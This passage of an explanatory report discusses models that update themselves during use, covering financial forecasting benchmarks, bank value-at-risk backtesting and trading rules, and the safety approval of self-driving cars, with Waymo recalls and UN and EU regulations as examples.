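On 336-day forecasts, FAC reduced the error by 9% and CoRE by 71%. Wang and colleagues left out 720-day forecasts because, with their batches, no outcomes would be complete before the data ended. Even an adapter that updated after every forecast could hardly benefit at this length. The exchange-rate dataset covers about 7,400 days, and the last fifth, used for testing, has room for about 760 forecasts of 720 days. The first outcome is complete 720 days later, so only the last 40 or so forecasts could use it. CoRE nevertheless cut one forecaster's average error at this length by 85%.

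The harm rates for COSA and CoRE are therefore probably too low, and the 44.6% for TAFAS is a better guide. TAFAS also learns from the part of a forecast period that has already passed, but when Wang and colleagues restricted it to completed outcomes, its error on electricity data hardly changed in most settings.

### What remained after correction

Lau and colleagues proposed an online method without leakage, DSOF. A slow stream of updates uses only completed forecasts. A fast stream uses the newest observation at once and fills in the unknown rest of the period with the model's own forecasts. They compared models trained once, on the first 20% of the data, with versions that continued to learn. These are the squared errors for exchange rates 48 days ahead:

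| Forecaster | Frozen | Updated with DSOF |
|---|---|---|
| FITS | 0.178 | 0.176 |
| DLinear | 0.194 | 0.192 |
| iTransformer | 0.209 | 0.218 |
| PatchTST | 1.107 | 0.213 |
| FSNet | 1.366 | 0.270 |

Updating greatly improved the poor forecasters but barely helped the good ones. The best frozen model was within about 1% of the best updated one, so a firm would gain far more by choosing a suitable forecaster than by adapting a poor one. The test also favoured adaptation, because the frozen models were trained on the first fifth of the data and never retrained, which few firms would do.

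Without leaked outcomes, older updating methods could fail badly. On road-traffic data, one of them had an error of 10¹⁵ with one forecaster and 10¹⁸ with another when forecasting one step ahead. On exchange rates with delayed feedback, *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) reports an error of 3.486 for FSNet, compared with 0.542 for a plain network of the type FSNet builds on and 0.412 for the paper's own method. That method keeps a separate forecaster for each kind of condition and reuses it when the condition returns, so the system does not have to relearn from late labels.

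The learning rate also matters more when labels arrive late. On one benchmark in *Training on the Future* (2026), the error of one update rule rose from 0.80 to 1.31 as the delay grew from one step to 96. The same kind of rule with a learning rate ten times higher diverged at every delay.

Some of the remaining benefit may be achievable without changing the weights. *FreshCast* (2026) keeps the forecaster frozen and adds new observations to a memory that it uses for each forecast. Its errors were 7% to 14% lower than those of six online updating methods on the same forecaster. Retraining all of a model's weights every day lowered the error by only 0.10%.

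### Intervals for volatility

For daily forecasts, the delay is short enough for prediction intervals to adjust as well. Gibbs and Candès tested adaptive conformal inference, their rule for widening intervals after misses, on the volatility of four stocks: Nvidia, AMD, BlackBerry and Fannie Mae. They measured each day's volatility by the squared return and forecast it with GARCH, a standard model in which

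tomorrow's variance = ω + a · (today's return)² + b · (today's variance forecast).

They refitted ω, a and b to the last 1,250 trading days, about five years. Like a network with memory, the forecast can therefore react to a single bad day while the weights change slowly.

The intervals had a target of 90% coverage, and Gibbs and Candès checked coverage over moving 500-day periods. With fixed-level intervals, coverage at times drifted well away from 90%, while with adaptive ones it stayed close. This result depended on measuring each error relative to the forecast, because an error that is ordinary in a crisis would be enormous in a quiet year. With absolute errors, coverage varied much more widely, even under the adaptive rule.

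### Counting the days that exceed a loss limit

Banks also have to check how often losses exceed a predicted limit. Value-at-risk (VaR) at 99% is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on 1% of trading days, and a day with a larger loss is called an exception. Under the rules of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, a bank that uses its own model for capital requirements counts its exceptions over 250 days. A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

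Zero to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone and ten or more in the red zone. If exceptions are independent, the probability of each zone depends on the true exception rate as follows:

| True rate | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A correct model has five or more exceptions about 11% of the time, so a yellow-zone result is weak evidence of a fault. If losses exceed a model's VaR twice as often as they should, the model still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. The multiplier that converts VaR into required capital is a third higher in the red zone than in the green zone.

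The count ignores timing, so five exceptions in one week have the same effect as five spread over the year. It also favors caution, because a bank that sets its limit too high stays in the green zone, although it must then hold more capital.

A bank could use adaptive conformal inference to keep the number of exceptions down, but the VaR limit might become useless. With a 1% target and the usual step size, the rule allows at most five exceptions in 250 days. It would ensure this by setting an unlimited VaR for 97 trading days after three exceptions in a row.

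The Basel Committee's newer framework for market risk keeps the test for the whole bank and adds one for each trading desk. A desk loses the right to use its model after more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year. The EU has postponed this framework until January 2027.

### March 2020

In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by more than 2.5% on ten days. The largest fall was 12%, on 16 March. An investor who held the index and kept a 99% limit of 2.5% would have gone from green to red within a month.

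The earlier arithmetic shows why a slow model would have trouble. If volatility doubles, a bank using a 250-day window can expect 4.7 exceptions in the next 50 days instead of 0.5. Conditions in March changed much more than in this example.

Under the usual rules, these exceptions would have raised banks' capital requirements just as markets were falling, which could have pushed banks to sell. On 30 March the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the effect of new exceptions by reducing another capital charge for six months. On 16 April the European Central Bank temporarily lowered the part of the multiplier that supervisors set themselves, so that banks could continue to trade and provide liquidity. In June the EU changed its law to let supervisors disregard, case by case, exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from a deficiency in the model.

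That condition is difficult to apply to a model that adapts. If volatility jumps overnight, no model that learns from past prices could have raised its limit in time, so the first exceptions do not show a deficiency. But exceptions six weeks later may come from a window that is too long, which is a deficiency. The total number of exceptions does not distinguish these cases, so a supervisor has to look at when the exceptions happened and how quickly the limit rose.

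Regulators also restrict how fast a bank's VaR may adapt. EU capital rules require at least a year of historical data, but allow a shorter period after a sharp rise in volatility. If VaR fell after every quiet month, banks could take larger positions shortly before the next crisis.

### When many models adapt alike

An update that is sensible for one firm can be dangerous if many firms make it together. Suppose funds with €100 billion in shares keep their risk constant by selling as volatility rises. If measured volatility goes from 10% to 12.5% a year, each fund cuts its position by a fifth, and together they sell €20 billion. These sales move prices, which raises measured volatility again and leads to more selling. If each round of selling is half as large as the last, the total is €40 billion. If each round is at least as large as the last, the selling continues until other buyers step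 in or someone halts trading.

During the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a fund used an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, according to the two US market regulators. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders then began passing contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. The program adapted as designed, but its design assumed that higher volume meant the market could absorb more sales.

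Adapting can also make models more alike. If two firms with different models both retrain on the same recent prices with short windows, the models gradually lose the differences that came from older data. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, warned that widespread use of similar AI models and data could make trading more correlated.

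An ordinary backtest cannot reveal this risk because it is open-loop. To test for it, a firm would need to simulate a market in which many adaptive models trade with each other, and the result would depend on the firm's assumptions about its competitors' models.

### Changing a model and stopping it

A bank in the EU needs its supervisor's permission to materially change an approved market-risk model. The detailed EU regulation on such changes does not cover refitting the model to new data with the approved methods. A bank can therefore get an update rule approved and let it change the parameters, but may need new permission to change the rule. The testing approach described earlier also fixes the update rule and lets the weights change. In the UK, model-risk principles in force since May 2024 require banks with approved internal models to have all their models independently validated, with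 more scrutiny for the most important ones.

EU rules for trading algorithms, which took effect in 2018, require a firm to test an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The firm must also have limits on the size and price of orders, alerts within five seconds of a problem, and a way to cancel all outstanding orders immediately. If a model changes a little every day, it is unclear when the small updates add up to a substantial one. A firm can decide this in advance by setting a limit on how far the model may move from the last tested version and rerunning the full tests when the model reaches that limit.

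The emergency stop must work independently of the model because even an ordinary software update can make a trading system malfunction. In August 2012, Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and the old code on that server sent millions of unintended orders.

Exchanges can also stop the whole market. In the US, trading in shares pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, pauses again if the fall reaches 13%, and ends for the day if it reaches 20%. The 15-minute pauses do not apply near the end of the day. Falls of 7% paused trading four times in March 2020.

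A trading pause gives people time to check their models and interrupts a cycle of automated selling. But a firm cannot sell during a pause, and the price may be much lower when trading resumes. The firm therefore has to keep its position small enough that it could survive such a fall without selling.

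## Safety approval and software updates in road vehicles

A bank supervisor can approve a rule for updating a risk model and then let the parameters change, but vehicle approval usually starts from a particular version of the software. In Europe and Japan, an authority must approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve new systems in advance but investigates possible defects, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) explains. Both approaches depend on cars running software that engineers have tested. If a car changes its model's weights while driving in fog, it is running untested software within seconds.

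### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The law firm Sidley's commentary *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the safety case as the central approach of new UN rules on automated driving.

For the car in fog, the claim might be that it can always stop before hitting a stationary obstacle. The argument is that the car detects obstacles 50 metres ahead, slows to 20 m/s when the fog alarm goes off, and can stop within 50 metres from that speed. Each step needs its own evidence, because the claim loses its support if any step fails.

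| Step | Evidence | After the perception model adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Perception detects obstacles at 50 metres in fog | Track tests in fog | The tests apply only to the original weights |
| The alarm detects the fog | Recorded drives into fog | Holds if the alarm uses a separate frozen network |
| The car slows to 20 m/s | Tests of the speed limiter | Holds if the limiter is separate |
| The car can stop within 50 metres | Brake tests | Holds |
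| The planner brakes for what perception detects | Closed-loop simulation | Needs new tests, because the planner's inputs have changed |
| Each car runs the tested software | Version number and checksum | False |

The last step matters most because it connects the test results to the cars that customers use. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and changing a single weight in the file will almost certainly change the checksum.

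Engineers can repair the safety argument by making a claim about every model the update rule could produce, but then they need evidence about all of those models. They can also design the system so that the claim does not depend on the adapted model. Suppose the frozen network detects 95% of obstacles at 50 metres. If it keeps running alongside the adapted network and the car brakes for anything either one detects, detection cannot fall below 95%, however badly the adapted network performs. However, the car will brake needlessly more often. If the frozen network causes one false stop per 1,000 kilometres and the adapted one causes two, the car could make up to three.

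### What the engineering standards cover

Three voluntary standards help engineers build such a case. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though every part works as designed, such as when a working camera cannot see through fog. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, try to shrink the hazardous groups, and keep looking for new hazards after the car goes on sale. But the sorting applies to a particular model, and when its weights change, a scenario that engineers tested and found safe can become hazardous.

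ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which deals with machine learning in vehicles, covers assurance arguments, measures during operation, and training and test data. In test-time adaptation, the training data are images collected while driving, and no engineer checks them before the model learns from them.

UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, requires a safety case for an automated vehicle but sets no pass mark for road tests. It has manufacturers link measurements, called safety performance indicators, to the claims in the case, so that a bad value shows that a claim is false. In the fog example, an indicator could be the share of stationary obstacles that the car first detects at less than 50 metres. The car can measure this without labels, because a parked lorry that it detects at 30 metres was also there at 50. However, the indicator leaves out obstacles that the car never detects, so it would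 improve if an adapted model went from detecting standing pedestrians late to missing them altogether.

### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, governs software updates in countries that apply it. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects anything an authority has approved. The manufacturer must also keep a register of software versions, with data for verifying them. The regulation defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including changes to configuration parameters. This definition does not clearly cover weights that change inside the car, because they do not arrive in a package. Even so, if 3,000 cars share a version number but each has different weights, the register cannot show what each car is running.

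In about 2021, a participant in the UN working party on automated vehicles listed continuous learning in individual vehicles, as opposed to the fleet, among the issues that regulators still had to address, according to session notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. According to the site's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the car manufacturers' association supported the working party's view on online learning, which was that a new version of AI software needs its own approval if it affects an approved function. If every update of the weights counted as a new version, a car that adapts ten times a second would need 36,000 approvals an hour.

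Later guidance, put before the UN's vehicle forum in November 2023 and summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, recommended that AI software updates not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. As with trading algorithms, it is unclear when many small updates add up to a significant one. A 2025 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs noted that approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI.

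Existing rules deal with poor visibility through measures that involve no learning. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without driver input. It requires a strategy for conditions that shorten the sensors' range, and gives as examples refusing to activate, handing control back to the driver, and slowing down.

A broader regulation, No. 185, covers automated driving systems in general. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it in June 2026 (UN News, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July, which started a six-month objection period. Unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, the regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027. A parallel document covers countries such as the US that do not use UN type approvals.

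According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. This should make it easier to assess an unusual system, but authorities will have to judge the safety argument for each one. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in May 2026 the group that drafted the rules listed "system updates and thresholds" as remaining work.

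### How far the EU AI Act applies

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act suit adapting systems well. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A car that steers off-centre and then learns from the off-centre images is in such a loop. Under Article 43, a substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. A change to a learning system does not count as a substantial modification if the provider defined the change and its effect on performance at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

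A manufacturer could use this approach to define which weights may change, how far they may move and what performance the system must maintain. The performance requirement is harder to ensure, because limits on weights are easy to enforce but do not directly limit how many pedestrians the system misses.

Neither provision applies directly to the approval of cars. The Act lists vehicle type-approval laws in a separate group of product laws, and most of its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to products under those laws. When the European Commission writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components, it must take certain requirements of the Act into account. These include Article 15, so vehicle rules could also cover feedback loops. Article 43 is not among them, so an exemption for planned changes would need a separate decision.

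The European Commission set out the EU's own rules for driverless vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) and amended them in March with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The original rules allowed up to 1,500 registrations a year of each vehicle type. The amendment lifts this limit for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. It also requires a process for assessing planned changes to the conditions in which the parking system operates.

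### The flooded road

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns its cars and can update them all centrally. Its filings with NHTSA, discussed below, show how it responds when its fleet handles certain conditions badly, how long a central fix takes, and how hard the fix is to verify. None of these filings describes a car that changed its own model, so they are not evidence about test-time adaptation.

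On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. SFist, a San Francisco news site, reported that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio. The car needed to stop, although slowing down is often a sensible first response to unfamiliar conditions.

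Waymo restricted its fleet the same day, using weather-related controls to keep cars away at times of higher flood risk and changing the cars' maps to exclude some faster roads. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles capable of driverless operation. The restrictions were an interim remedy. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, NHTSA required Waymo to file an amended report describing the permanent remedy, which was still in development.

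This response narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) without fixing the fault in the driving software. It was quick because Waymo did not have to show that a new model could handle floods. But it works only where someone can predict the danger, and a weather limit would not be triggered by a water main bursting on a sunny day.

SFist suggests that the behaviour may have been an overcorrection, because some earlier cars had stopped in traffic at small puddles. If so, engineers who tested the change only on small puddles would have judged it a success.

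### The school buses

In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do.

The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had caused no known problem of this kind before. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified the car as blocking the school bus and moved on. The engineers' change to one component had led to a fault in another, just as adapting perception can cause faults in a planner.

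| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the faulty release |
| Mid-September | Broad deployment |
| 22 September | First known incident, found through Waymo's own monitoring |
| October | Engineers identify the cause and develop a fix |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to deploy the fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |

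Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the update had made its vehicles perform better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

The Austin school district had counted 19 incidents by November, and it reported a 20th that occurred after Waymo said it had fixed the fault (CBS News, *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*). The total had reached 23 by late January, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

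A later incident, in Austin on 12 January, had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

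Removing the first fault would not have prevented this incident. The incident also shows a risk in asking people for labels during operation. The car's question was the right one, but the answer was wrong, and a model updated on it would have learned that the bus was not a school bus with active signals.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. It will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

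A query does not establish that the fix failed. The total number of incidents is confidential in the filing, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes. Without that number and the number of buses the cars encountered, outsiders cannot calculate whether the incident rate fell. NHTSA's count also covers a much longer period after the fix than before it, so most incidents could have happened after the fix even if the rate fell.

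Waymo's reply is also incomplete. The period without citations is encouraging, but it includes the summer holidays. An incident also leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it, and the first known incident did not lead to one.

Even with complete data, it takes time to show that a rare fault is gone. Blad quotes Peña as saying that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. Suppose the cars have 3,000 encounters a week and break the law in two. To show with 95% confidence that a fix has cut this rate by at least a factor of ten, Waymo would need about 45,000 encounters without a violation, which would take 15 school weeks. Simulated replays of known incidents are much faster, but they mainly test the cause that engineers have already found.

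### Closed lanes and a power cut

Waymo's problems with motorway construction zones also returned after a fix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April in which cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted motorway driving again, updated the fleet's software from 16 to 29 June, and began resuming motorway trips on 25 June.

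In November, California barred Waymo from its motorways after further construction-zone incidents, and the company halted motorway driving across the US. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then filed a new recall over closed lanes and was still developing a remedy. The fleet had 4,488 vehicles by then, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

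Reliance on remote staff is another weakness. When a large power cut switched off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm how to proceed. SFist reports that the requests overwhelmed the staff and that cars stalled in traffic, adding to gridlock.

Asking a person for help is a reasonable fallback for a single car, but the cars in a fleet share the same staff. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. If the requests are evenly spread, they keep eight or nine people busy. If a power cut makes every car send a request every five minutes, the company needs 100 people. A distribution shift often affects many cars at once, so engineers cannot plan the fallback as if requests were independent.

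### Learning in each car or updating the fleet

Adaptation inside the car is much faster than a software release. The school-bus fix reached the last car 56 days after the first known incident, while a car in fog has to adjust within seconds. But Waymo's same-day response to the flood shows that a manufacturer can restrict its cars quickly while it works on their software.

| | Adaptation in each car | Central software update | Central restriction on driving |
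|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds or minutes, if it works | Usually weeks | The same day in the flood case |
| Tests before use | Of the update rule, but not of the new weights | Of the version that every car will run | Of the new limits and maps |
| Traceability | Requires a record of each car's weights | One version number for many cars | Version number plus a record of maps and limits |
| Reach of an error | One car, or many that adapt alike | Potentially every car | Potentially every car, mostly as lost service |
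| Reversal | Restore the original weights | Send the earlier version | Lift the limits |

A central release can spread a fault to every car. The seven cars that entered closed lanes on one day in May all ran the same generation of Waymo's system. Releasing software in stages limits this risk, but mainly for faults that appear often. If 3,000 cars have two school-bus violations a week, a trial group of 30 would have about one every 50 weeks at the same rate.

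Large fleets also reveal rare faults sooner. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened. An incident in one car is evidence about every car running the same software, but it is weaker evidence about the others when each car has its own weights.

Adapting each car separately does not guarantee that the cars will make different errors. Cars with the same starting weights and update rule will tend to learn the same mistake in the same fog. The manufacturer then has a citywide fault but no one software version to recall, because each car has updated its own weights.

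Manufacturers can also combine the two methods by training several sets of weights centrally, for example for fog, snow and night, testing each one, and letting the car select between them. The sets can be small enough to store easily, and the car can switch as soon as it detects the conditions. Every set has a checksum, and the safety case has to cover only the listed sets and the switching rule. The car could still select the wrong set, and there may be no suitable set for a condition that engineers did not foresee. But this method keeps much of the speed of adaptation and is far easier to approve.

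### What an approver should ask

An approver who receives an application for an adapting car should get specific answers to these questions:

1. What can change, and how far? The manufacturer should list the adjustable weights and set a fixed limit around the tested model. A limit that moves along with the weights, as in P²-TTA, is not enough.
2. Which steps of the safety case use the adapted model? Each one needs evidence for every model within the limit, or a safeguard that works whatever the model does.
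3. Is adapting better than slowing down? The comparison should include the frozen model at a lower speed. If it is as safe at 15 m/s as the adapted model at 20 m/s, adaptation gains 5 m/s of speed and no safety.
4. What protects the car before adaptation starts to help? The answer should cover the first foggy frame, the delay before the alarm and the time the updates need.
5. How will the system detect that adaptation has made it worse? The manufacturer should demonstrate this with a model that is confidently wrong, because alarms based on uncertainty can miss it.
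6. Can investigators reconstruct the model that was driving before a crash? They need the weights, the sensor data and the version of the update rule, and the record has to survive the crash.
7. What happens if the whole fleet meets the same conditions at once? The test should include remote staff, network capacity and cars that all try to stop in the same streets.
8. Who can switch adaptation off across the fleet, and how quickly? Engineers should test the switch on cars that have already adapted a great deal, including cars without a network connection.
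9. Which changes need a new approval? The list should include the update rule, the learning rate, the limits, the reset policy and the monitor.
10. How will anyone know that a fix has worked? The manufacturer and the authority should agree before its release on what counts as an incident and how many encounters they need. The authority should receive both numbers.

If the answers are incomplete, the approver can let the manufacturer run the adapting model in the background while the approved model drives. The manufacturer can then compare the two directly in real fog without using untested weights to steer the car. Because this comparison is open-loop, the manufacturer would still need closed-loop tests before asking to put the adapting model in control.
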